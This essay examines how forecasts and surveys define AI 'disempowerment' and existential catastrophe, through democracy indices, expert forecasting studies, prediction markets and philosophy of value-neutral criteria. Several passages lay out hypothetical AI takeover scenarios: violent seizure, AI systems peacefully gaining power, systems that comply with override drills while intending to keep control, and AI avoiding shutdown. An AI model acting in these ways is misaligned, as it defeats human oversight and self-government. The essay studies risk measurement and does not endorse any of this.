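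In the institute's defence, it was looking for early signs of catastrophic risk, and experts judged this question one of the most informative. A fever can be a useful sign of infection without being what "infection" means. The complaint is about the question's label. If it were called "Will AI systems restrict many people's access to basic services?", people would be less likely to read the answer as a judgement about who governs.

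The thresholds also take existing restrictions as a guide. According to the question, about 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of a felony conviction. If AI systems took over enforcing those laws, the share of people they kept from voting would still be below the 5% threshold. Someone who considers the laws unjust might object that this 2.5% should count too.

### How political scientists measure democracy

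The trigger for voting applies only in a "liberal democratic country", so someone must first decide which countries qualify. Political scientists have worked on that problem for decades and still disagree about the results.

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project asks experts on each country to rate factors such as the fairness of its elections and the independence of its courts. It publishes separate scores for electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian democracy, so people can use the data without first agreeing on what democracy is. For example, someone who thinks democracy is mainly about choosing governments can use the electoral score, and someone who also cares about equal influence can use the egalitarian one.

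V-Dem's scores show a worldwide decline in democracy in recent years. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng checked this with more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. One possible explanation they raised was that V-Dem's expert raters had become more pessimistic and were giving the same conditions lower ratings.

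Researchers connected with V-Dem replied that objective indicators can miss subtler changes, such as government pressure on judges or editors, and that choosing and coding the indicators also takes judgment. A ruler who wins unfairly without cancelling elections may leave few traces in the results. Expert ratings can mislead too, because an expert who expects decline may see it in ambiguous evidence.

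The comfortable case would be hard to detect with the objective indicators. AI systems could make every important decision, whoever won office, while governments still lost half of all elections and no journalist went to prison. Experts might notice this, but their ratings would then depend on how much influence they think an elected government needs.

### An index of gradual disempowerment

Research on disempowerment is at a much earlier stage. Moon and Boudreaux report that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the loss of human decision-making. One project discussed in the 2025 interview with Wiblin was a Gradual Disempowerment Index, intended to track how much agency people are losing over time.

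*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sketches a score for human agency that runs from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong influence. It presents the score as shorthand and acknowledges that assessing human influence involves judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests are represented. The score also doesn't show how influence is shared, so a world where everyone has some influence and one where a few people have nearly all of it could both score 0.5. Even a score of 0 wouldn't show that disempowerment was permanent, because people might still have a realistic way to recover their influence.

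An index that combines several scores has the same problem as a menu that combines leisure with a vote. Suppose researchers rate a present-day country and the comfortable case on three scales from 0 to 1:

| | Present-day country | Comfortable case |
|---|---|---|
| Material security | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Choice in private life | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Influence over law and government | 0.5 | 0 |
| Index with equal weights | 0.57 | 0.63 |
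| Index with 80% of the weight on government | 0.52 | 0.19 |

People gain power by moving to the comfortable case if the weights are equal, but lose most of it under the other weights. Researchers could publish the three scores separately, as V-Dem does. Readers who disagree about the weights could then at least agree that influence over government had fallen from 0.5 to 0.

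## What happens to forecasts that use these words or replace them with numbers?

To forecast whether AI will disempower humanity, people can replace "disempower" with numbers that anyone could check, or keep the word and appoint a judge to decide whether it applies. Numbers may leave out some of the futures that prompted the question. For example, the five triggers for "administrative disempowerment" leave out a future in which people live comfortably but their votes have no effect. A judge can consider every case, but the forecast then depends partly on what the judge is likely to think.

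### Twenty-two forecasters and one definition

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in which the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 "skeptics", mostly superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions), and 11 "concerned" specialists, such as AI safety researchers. It picked skeptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and it expected the concerned group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

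All 22 participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that starts before 2100 and keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. The participants then read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

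The skeptics' and the concerned group's forecasts hardly converged. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them gave the growing political response to AI as their reason.

The groups were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI pushing typical well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. (The median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022.)

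| Outcome | Skeptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | About 170 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The researchers changed both the period and the outcomes between the first and last rows, so comparing those rows doesn't show that the groups mainly disagreed about which outcomes to count.

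The third row, which widens the set of outcomes but keeps the 2100 deadline, helps to separate the two changes. Widening the set cuts the ratio from about 170 to 4.6, and extending the deadline then cuts it to 1.3. In percentage points, widening the set increases the gap from 20 to 27, and extending the deadline narrows it to 10. The wider definition therefore accounts for most of the fall in the ratio but none of the fall in the percentage-point gap.

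The skeptics thought trouble was likely to come later. Their medians for the wider set were 12% for the century after 2100 and 20% for the eight centuries after that, compared with 3% and 1% for the concerned group. (The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, not 30%, because medians don't have to add up.)

Even the wider set leaves out futures in which people are thriving but powerless. These would fall into another category, in which powerful AI is in use, typical well-being is above 8 and the population hasn't halved. Rosenberg and colleagues summarise this category as everything going fine. The concerned group gave it a median probability of 38% and the skeptics gave it 13.5%, but nobody knows how much of either figure was for futures in which people still governed themselves.

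### What the numbers left out

The researchers originally wanted a definition of existential catastrophe closer to Toby Ord's. They interviewed several experts but found no satisfactory resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and especially not for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Their concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

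One participant's forecast fell from 65% to 55% because they had given more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans don't immediately die out. They now put the chance of a takeover without extinction at 10%. They may have been just as worried about AI taking over as before, but a takeover without extinction counts under the definition only if it also leads to an almost total collapse.

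Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He saw little reason for the economy to collapse, since he expected AI to make it grow enormously. He also thought whoever was in power would probably keep some humans around.

In one of Greenblatt's scenarios, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully in the economy and eventually acquire most of the world's power and resources without killing anyone. He counted this as an existential catastrophe, but accepted that people might disagree about how bad it was, since everyone already alive could live a full life with reasonable resources.

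The concerned participants seem to have expected more deaths than Greenblatt did, since their median probability that over 60% of humanity would die was 32%. He acknowledged that they seemed to disagree with him.

He also objected to a question about AI displacing humans. The researchers asked when, if ever, participants expected to agree that AI had become "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and that its power exceeded ours by at least as much as ours exceeded that of other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never".

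Greenblatt found these answers hard to interpret because it wasn't clear which scenarios counted as displacement. People might defer to AI advisers that truly represented their interests, gradually turn themselves into AIs, or carefully choose AI successors. He suggested asking instead when AI systems would surpass present-day humans by as much as humans surpass field mice.

The researchers replied that they had added the question because some participants and early readers were most worried about AI takeover. They agreed that the question was highly imperfect and could count good outcomes as displacement. They found Greenblatt's suggestion useful but pointed out that it didn't directly address takeover. An AI system can be far more capable than people and still obey them. They also thought the 405-year gap reflected a major difference in what the groups expected to happen. That is plausible,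 because a different reading of the question might move someone's answer by decades but probably not by four centuries.

Greenblatt then proposed another test of takeover, based on whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. This is close to Pettit's idea of domination, and it describes an ability without judging it. But friendly systems that people had deliberately put in charge would also meet this test. He therefore added that either people must not have intended the systems as successors, or those who appointed them would later think that keeping control or appointing better-aligned systems would have been much better. A judge would then have to decide what people had intended and whether they would regret their choice.

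The numerical definition needed judges too. AI would count as the cause of a catastrophe only if more than 80% of a panel of the project funder's researchers believed that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI developed after 2022. The panel would also settle borderline cases in which people chose to become digital beings. In practice, the panel could never have made these rulings, because nobody would be left to serve on it after extinction, and a collapse would take a million years to confirm. The definition was still useful because it gave 22 people the same outcome to think about.

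### How the wording changes the answers

Surveys reach far more people than an eight-week debate, but they usually keep the contested words. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and every year from 2022 to 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The survey included three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

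One version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this outcome. A second asked for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause it, and a third added a 100-year limit to the first. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%, depending on the version.

The median probability of disaster was 5% when the question asked about AI advances in general, but 10% when it asked about the inability to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster, so its probability should not be higher. Each respondent saw only one version, so the medians could differ this way without any individual being inconsistent. Perhaps mentioning a particular cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

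None of these versions settles whether a future in which people are comfortable but permanently powerless counts. A respondent who expects that future has to make a value judgment about whether such powerlessness is as severe as extinction.

Small changes in wording also make surveys harder to compare. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the first version of the question and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the 5% median from the AI researchers. The added word may have contributed to the gap, but the Harvard respondents had also chosen to attend the event and picked from ranges instead of writing their own figures. More than two years of AI progress had also passed between the surveys.

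Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing of the extinction question promotes a particular view of AI. A survey that never mentioned extinction would avoid this problem, but it couldn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is.

### What newer panels ask

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June 2026. The institute used numbers to define two sizes of disaster, one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and another in which it leads to the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

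The median expert gave the smaller disaster a 62% chance of happening by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. The experts' median forecast for the larger disaster by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A headline that "experts expect an AI catastrophe" could be true of the smaller disaster but badly misleading about the larger one. The smaller disaster's threshold also implies $2 billion per death, 100 times the figure implied by California's law.

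Specifying a precise death toll still left room for disagreement about causes. The institute also asked for the probability of a catastrophe from any cause, and calculated how much of that risk each respondent attributed to AI. In forecasts that assumed rapid progress, the median share was about two-thirds. Some respondents gave a high share because they thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others disagreed and treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. If both sides in a war used AI to choose targets, the first group might count it as an AI catastrophe and the second as an ordinary war, even though they agreed on the number of deaths.

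In the same survey, the institute covered political power by asking how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would classify as authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia were already classified that way. The median expert put the chance of at least four at about 25% if AI progress is rapid. As with V-Dem's scores, the answer depends partly on how the people who compile the index apply their criteria.

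### Letting someone judge

A resolution council is a panel that agrees in advance to decide questions that have no clear data source. Its members could read about a borderline case, debate it and vote. This helps when the facts are known and the wording is vague, but less when the facts are missing, because the panel may then know no more than the forecasters did.

LEAP combines a panel with numerical criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of whether more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms highly skilled professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert forecast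 was 80%. The criteria limit what the panellists can reasonably say, but someone still has to decide which tasks count as useful.

On prediction markets, the person who writes a question often decides how it resolves. *Which AI future will we get?*, a Manifold market open until 2150, offers five futures based on a list by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In one, autonomous AI systems act as "benevolent gods", which is close to the comfortable case. In another, AI does great harm but civilisation continues. In a third, AI causes extinction "or similar".

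One commenter asked whether it would count as a dystopia if AI concentrated power among the rich, and another asked for an example of "great harm". The author promises to use judgment and calls the market "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market".

The author also plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide to the verdict, but reserves the right to overrule them. This is circular because traders have a reason to bet on what they expect other traders to believe, and their bets can then influence the verdict. Traders also have little reason to bet on extinction, since nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

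Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, avoided that last problem in another Manifold market. He asked what the reason will be if AGI has an "okay" outcome. To be okay, an outcome must achieve at least 20% of the value of the best attainable future, and people already alive must not die or suffer some other awful fate.

Applying the 20% threshold requires a judgment about what is valuable, because nobody can measure the value of the best attainable future without one. In the comfortable case, traders would have to predict how much value Yudkowsky saw in a future without self-government and whether he thought permanent powerlessness was an awful fate. His published views might help them, but they would still be betting partly on his judgment.

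### When a forecast is partly about the judges

People can easily mistake a forecast of what a panel will say for a forecast of what will happen, as the institute did with an earlier LEAP question. It asked respondents what percentage of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched what had happened. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the report after complaints.

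The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through the difference. Take someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. They expect the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to report it mistakenly 20% of the time if it doesn't. Their probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%

which is well above their own probability of rapid progress. The actual question was more complicated still, because it asked for a share of panellists instead of a probability. At least one superforecaster admitted to having misread it.

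Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking about the panel on the grounds that the institute can later check such forecasts, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. He also argued that an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still say something useful about what others will think. But titotal replied that one number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone could answer 50% because they trust the panel and think rapid progress is as likely as not, or because they think the panel will answer at random.

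The same problem arises with disempowerment, even if the judges make no factual mistakes. Suppose a forecaster, Ana, sees a 10% chance of a violent AI takeover, which any judge would call disempowerment. She sees a 40% chance of the comfortable case, and even odds that the judges will call it disempowerment. She is sure that they won't apply the word to anything else. Her forecast is

10% + (40% × 50%) = 30%

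Two other forecasters could give the same answer for very different reasons.

| Forecaster | Violent takeover | Comfortable case | Chance that judges call it disempowerment | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Ben | 28% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Carla | 5% | 25% | 100% | 30% |

Ben thinks a violent takeover is more than five times as likely as Carla does, but a survey that reported only the last column would show the same forecast for both. Changes over time would be just as hard to interpret. If Ana read an interview with the judges and raised her estimate of the chance that they would say yes from 50% to 75%, her forecast would rise to 40% without any news about AI.

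The survey could avoid mixing these probabilities by asking for them separately. It could ask how likely a violent takeover is, how likely the comfortable case is, described without the word "disempowerment", and how likely the judges would be to use that word if the comfortable case came about. Readers could then replace the third answer with their own judgment. Those who consider the comfortable case disempowerment would take Ana's forecast as 50%, Ben's as 48% and Carla's as 30%, while those who don't would take them as 10%, 28% and 5%.

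This is similar to titotal's suggestion that LEAP ask people directly how likely rapid progress is, and add separate questions about the panel that the institute can score later. A survey about disempowerment could test the third answer now by giving today's judges a detailed description of the comfortable case and asking for their verdict. Today's judges might not agree with judges who had grown up under AI government, but forecasters could at least check their guesses against that verdict.

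### How much of the disagreement is about words?

People often give a single figure for their "p(doom)", their probability of an AI disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for Yampolskiy. It notes that "doom" may mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

The ends of that range differ by a factor of about 10,000, far more than borderline cases are likely to explain. Counting the comfortable case as disempowerment raises Ana's forecast from 10% to 50%, a factor of only five, even though she considers that future unusually likely. Greenblatt complained that the numerical definition missed three-quarters of the catastrophe he expected, a factor of four.

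But most of the people on the list gave figures between 10% and 50%. Two of them could agree about what will happen and still give figures that far apart if only one of them counted the comfortable case. The list can't show whether this explains any of the differences.

The 2023 experiment is better evidence, because both groups answered the same question under the same numerical definition. Their medians still differed by a factor of about 170, and different meanings of "catastrophe" can't explain much of that. (A few people did overlook details. One skeptic raised a forecast after realising that a collapse before 2100 that led to extinction later would also count.)

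Including the comfortable case might well have widened the gap in percentage points. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans was 2045, so they probably thought such a future was much more likely this century than the skeptics did.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different expectations about the world. Skeptical and concerned participants disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. They also differed in how far they trusted long theoretical arguments. Evidence could settle some of this, but perhaps not soon. One of the best questions the participants found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, the researchers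 expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, so ignorance may explain some of their disagreement. But it is a poor explanation for the 2023 results, because those participants spent dozens of hours on the subject and could summarise each other's arguments well.

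The experiment can't show how much wording affects forecasts in general, because the institute chose people who already disagreed about extinction. Borderline cases probably matter most among people who agree that AI will end up in charge. If two people both expect Greenblatt's peaceful takeover, the one who welcomes it may report a p(doom) of 2% and the one who dreads it 80%.

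## Can any resolution criterion be value-neutral?

A forecaster who wants to keep the judges' opinions out of a forecast needs a criterion that they would all apply in the same way. "AI systems have killed more than 10% of humanity within five years" comes close. A socialist and a libertarian would count the same deaths, although one of them might think the forecaster should have asked about self-government instead.

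A criterion is neutral to apply if people with opposed values reach the same verdict when they use it, and neutral to choose if picking it over its rivals favours no one's values. Values can also affect the answer when someone decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a verdict.

### Describing without approving

Critics of the idea of value-free social science have argued that nobody can describe human affairs without judging them. The philosopher Leo Strauss said that a report on a concentration camp that avoided the word "cruel" would read as bitter satire. Ernest Nagel, in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961), replied that such critics confuse two senses of "value judgment".

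A vet who concludes that a dog is anaemic makes what Nagel called a characterising judgment. The vet compares the dog's blood with a standard, which takes some judgment because the normal number of red cells varies with age and altitude. Saying that anaemia is bad is an appraising judgment. The vet can make the characterising judgment without the appraising one, but anyone who consistently deplores the dog's anaemia must be able to establish separately that the dog is anaemic.

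Nagel accepted that words like "cruel" usually both describe and evaluate, and that separating the two can be difficult and inconvenient, but he thought it was possible in principle. He also pointed out that natural scientists combine them, since a physicist who calls a clock inaccurate is criticising it as well as describing it.

Saying "AI systems make the large decisions and people can't overrule them" characterises the comfortable case, while adding "that is a terrible loss" appraises it. The person writing a criterion has to state the characterising part of what "disempowered" means and leave out the appraisal.

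A value-neutral criterion may not always be possible. Nagel allowed that a sociologist might call a community's attitude to its gods "mercenary" from a total impression, without being able to give exact grounds. But then nobody else can easily check whether the sociologist's own values shaped that impression.

Political philosophers distinguish value-free definitions from value-neutral ones. A value-free definition contains no evaluative words, while a value-neutral definition favours none of a particular set of ethical views. "Humanity is disempowered if fewer than half of all countries hold elections" is value-free and would be easy to resolve, but it favours people who think elections are what matters. "Humanity is disempowered if it loses power that it is entitled to keep" is neutral between rival theories of what people are entitled to, but it is evaluative and would be almost impossible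 to resolve.

People can have ethical reasons for wanting value-free wording. A legislator may think it unfair to fine a company under a rule whose meaning depends on the judge's politics. So even a criterion with no value words in it may have been chosen for ethical reasons.

### Three criteria for one question

Suppose a forecasting site asks whether humanity will be disempowered by 2100, and three people each propose a descriptive criterion. All three criteria concern countries that together contain most of the world's population. The criteria refer to "large decisions", meaning passing national laws, setting national budgets and ordering the use of military force.

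- **Seizure:** AI systems gained control of the large decisions by killing, injuring or imprisoning people.
- **No override:** AI systems make the large decisions, and no human vote, court or official can reverse them.
- **Share:** AI systems make more than 90% of the large decisions without a human approving each one.

The site applies these to three possible futures. In a violent takeover, AI systems kill a billion people and seize power, and the survivors can't remove them. In the comfortable case, people peacefully hand over the decisions to AI systems and live well, but can't take them back. In a revocable delegation, AI systems make the same decisions as in the comfortable case, but people can vote to reverse any of them or end the whole arrangement.

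| Criterion | Violent takeover | Comfortable case | Revocable delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Yes | No | No |
| No override | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Vera thinks self-government is most of what makes a future worth having, and Omar cares only about how well people live. They can still agree on all nine verdicts, because no verdict requires a view about legitimacy or about what makes a life good. Each criterion can therefore be applied neutrally to these three futures.

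They would still disagree about which criterion answers the original question. Vera chooses "no override", because she thinks people have lost their power once they can't take it back. Omar chooses "seizure", because he doesn't think people in the comfortable case have lost anything important. Their friend Ines prefers "share". She thinks people who never make large decisions soon forget how, so a right to take them back means little.

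The choice of criterion can change a forecast by a factor of 11 even when the forecaster's expectations stay the same. A forecaster might put the chance of a violent takeover at 5%, the comfortable case at 20% and a revocable delegation at 30%, and expect humans to keep making the large decisions otherwise. Their probability that humanity will be disempowered is then 5% under "seizure", 25% under "no override" and 55% under "share".

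The site could try to be fair by going with the majority result of the three criteria. But the majority result is yes for the violent takeover and the comfortable case and no for the revocable delegation, which would match Vera's criterion in all three cases. Adding a fourth criterion very similar to Omar's would produce a tie on the comfortable case, so the result would depend on which criteria people had proposed.

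Applying a criterion neutrally also depends on careful drafting. If a minister signs 400 laws a day that AI systems have written, it isn't clear whether a human has approved each one. Ines would probably say no and Omar yes. The criterion's drafters could prevent that disagreement by requiring the minister to have spent at least an hour on each law, though they would then have to justify choosing an hour as the threshold.

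### Moving the value judgment

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation a "mixed claim" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. An example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". Psychologists may measure well-being by the balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, by people's satisfaction with their lives, or by how well they function, and choosing a measure commits them to a view of what is good for people. "AI will disempower humanity" is also a mixed claim if disempowerment means losing something that people ought to have.

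One way to remove the value judgment, in the spirit of Nagel's distinction, is to make the claim conditional, as in "If well-being is satisfaction with life, then long commutes reduce it". The three criteria make claims about disempowerment conditional in the same way. Alexandrova objects that this only moves the value judgment to the choice of which conditions to study.

Alexandrova considers three ways to avoid this problem. Researchers could adopt their community's own idea of well-being, but people in the same community disagree. They could study every idea of well-being, but there are too many, including the view that it consists in knowledge of God. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers or elected politicians. She replies that value judgments come up throughout the research, not only at the start, and that researchers learn about values from the facts they study. For instance,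 scholars who knew the consequences of divorce came to see it as a possible opportunity for growth and not merely as a loss.

This is a good argument about the science of well-being, but a forecasting site has an easier task. Publishing three questions takes little more effort than publishing one, and the questions need to cover only enough theories of power to distinguish the futures that people disagree about. But someone still has to choose the three questions, and many readers will see only the one that makes the headlines.

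Alexandrova worries that scientists may impose a standard of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. She also worries that they may not notice they have made a value judgment, like the British Treasury economist who insisted that "evaluation" simply means cost-benefit analysis.

AI research shows signs of the second problem. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. They found that 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between harms by severity, and only 14 of those included a principled justification for their method. Giving an insult and bomb-making instructions the same weight in a test implies that they are equally bad, even if the test's designers didn't intend that judgment.

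Alexandrova proposes three rules for mixed claims. Researchers should state their value assumptions, then check whether the result holds under each competing view. If it doesn't, they should put the choice to a public deliberation that includes experts, policymakers and the people affected. Britain's Office for National Statistics did something like this between 2010 and 2012, when it asked the public what a measure of national well-being should include.

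The second rule works well for the violent takeover because all three criteria are met, so people can declare that disempowerment has happened without first settling what it means. But the rule fails for the comfortable case, as it does for some questions about money and well-being. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether economic growth makes people better off therefore depends on the measure.

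The third rule is hard to follow for a question about 2100, because most of the people affected haven't been born. Deliberation today could give the chosen criterion some legitimacy, which is all Alexandrova claims for deliberation. But it couldn't show that people living under AI government would accept the choice.

### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose the site adopts the no-override criterion, and in 2100 a panel has to decide whether people can really reverse the AI systems' decisions. Once a year, officials order the systems to undo one decision as a drill, and the systems always comply. But systems that intended to keep power might also comply with drills. After studying the evidence, the panel concludes there is a 30% chance that the systems would refuse a real order, but it still has to answer yes or no.

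Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists constantly face this problem. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. This is now called the argument from inductive risk. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

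The panel's problem shows how it works. Let p be the probability that people have lost the power to override the systems, M the cost of missing this if it is true, and F the cost of a false alarm. Answering yes has the lower expected cost if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

A panellist who thinks missing the event would be four times as bad as a false alarm should answer yes whenever the probability that it has happened is above 20%. One who thinks a false alarm would be four times as bad as a miss should answer yes only above 80%. If both put the probability at 30%, they give opposite answers, although they accept the same criterion and agree about the evidence.

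Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to pet monkeys. The doctor needs to be much surer than the vet that the batch is safe, so no single verdict can suit them both. If the laboratory reports a probability, each can decide whether it is high enough. The panel could do the same by publishing its figure of 30%.

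Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious to his own view, and admitted that his account looks very unlike ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a probability for them.

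Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, agrees with Rudner and adds that values can matter before there are any data. In a study completed in 1978, researchers fed rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. A pathologist risks causing needless regulation by counting doubtful slides as cancer, and risks leaving people exposed by not counting them. Maine officials weakened the state's water standards after one of the re-examinations, which industry had sponsored.

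Douglas also repeats Rudner's point about probabilities and writes that, to her knowledge, his critics never addressed it. Jeffrey did address it briefly, on the last page of his paper. Philosophers still disagree about who is right. Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas has not refuted Jeffrey. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

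Another objection to the argument, from Nagel, is that a physicist choosing between two hypotheses about energy exchanges in atoms may have no values at stake beyond honest and careful inquiry. That seems right about some physics, but it doesn't much help a panel that has to announce whether humanity has lost its power.

Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by writing a standard of proof into the criterion. If the panel must answer yes only when override is more likely than not to fail, both panellists have to answer no at 30%. But the drafters have then made a value judgment in the panel's place. Their standard treats a missed disaster and a false alarm as equally bad, since F / (F + M) is one half only when F and M are equal. The panellists would also still have to interpret ambiguous drills, much as the pathologists had to interpret doubtful slides.

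None of this allows people to believe whatever suits them. Douglas distinguishes values from evidence and thinks values should help decide how much evidence is enough. A panellist who answers no because the alternative is too awful to contemplate is thinking wishfully.

### How far each side's argument goes

The best argument against neutrality is that, if thick words are shapeless, no descriptive rule can capture how they apply to new cases. Suppose that by 2100 people can still reverse all the AI systems' decisions but never want to, because the systems have shaped what they want. Under the no-override criterion, humanity has kept its power, but Vera would say that humanity has lost it more thoroughly than ever.

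Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that value-neutral benchmarks for AI are neither possible nor desirable. They argue that "intelligence" is a thick concept, because people use it to praise abilities as well as describe them. Some psychologists have tried to avoid arguments about which abilities count by studying *g*, a statistical factor based on the tendency of people who do well at one mental task to do well at others. But someone has to choose the tasks, and *g* doesn't settle where narrower abilities, such as working memory, begin and end. How a test will be used also influences what it covers. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, for example, developed the first intelligence test in 1905 to help schools identify pupils with learning difficulties.

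These arguments show that a criterion and the word it replaces won't apply to exactly the same cases, but not that people will disagree about the result of applying the criterion. Two psychologists with opposite views about the nature of intelligence, for example, can calculate the same *g* from the same scores.

The best argument for neutrality is that once people have stipulated a criterion, whether the world meets it is as empirical as any other question. "No vote can reverse this decision," for example, is a claim about what would happen if people voted. A stipulated meaning also doesn't have to match the ordinary one. When physicists say that a porter who carries a suitcase along a level platform at a steady speed does no work on it, they aren't criticizing the porter.

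But physicists don't conclude that the porter should go unpaid. People ask whether AI will disempower humanity because they want to know whether to prevent it, so they will take a "no" as reassurance. If the site had used the seizure criterion, that answer could rightly reassure Omar but badly mislead Vera. Greaves made a similar point about existential catastrophe, that people choose the description they believe identifies the cases that matter.

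Careful drafters can make the application of a criterion largely value-neutral, but the choice of criterion can be neutral only among people who agree on roughly which cases it should cover. Researchers on a 2023 forecasting project faced this difficulty with "unrecoverable dystopia", a term they gave up on defining.

### How famine got its numbers

People use the word "famine" to express horror, and often to accuse a government or an army, but it also has an agreed numerical definition. The definition comes from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), an international system for grading hunger that began in Somalia in 2004 and now covers more than 30 countries, according to peer.eu's *New international guidelines for food security and malnutrition analysis*.

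The IPC (2025) classifies an area as being in famine when it meets three thresholds:

- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a town of 100,000 people, the last threshold means 20 deaths a day, or about 1,800 in three months. Eastleigh Voice's *What is the threshold for famine and how hunger is tracked* gives a threshold of 4 deaths a day per 10,000 children.

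The IPC uses "catastrophe" as a technical term. It can classify a starving household as in catastrophe without classifying the surrounding area as in famine, if too few other households there are starving or if malnutrition and deaths haven't yet reached the famine thresholds.

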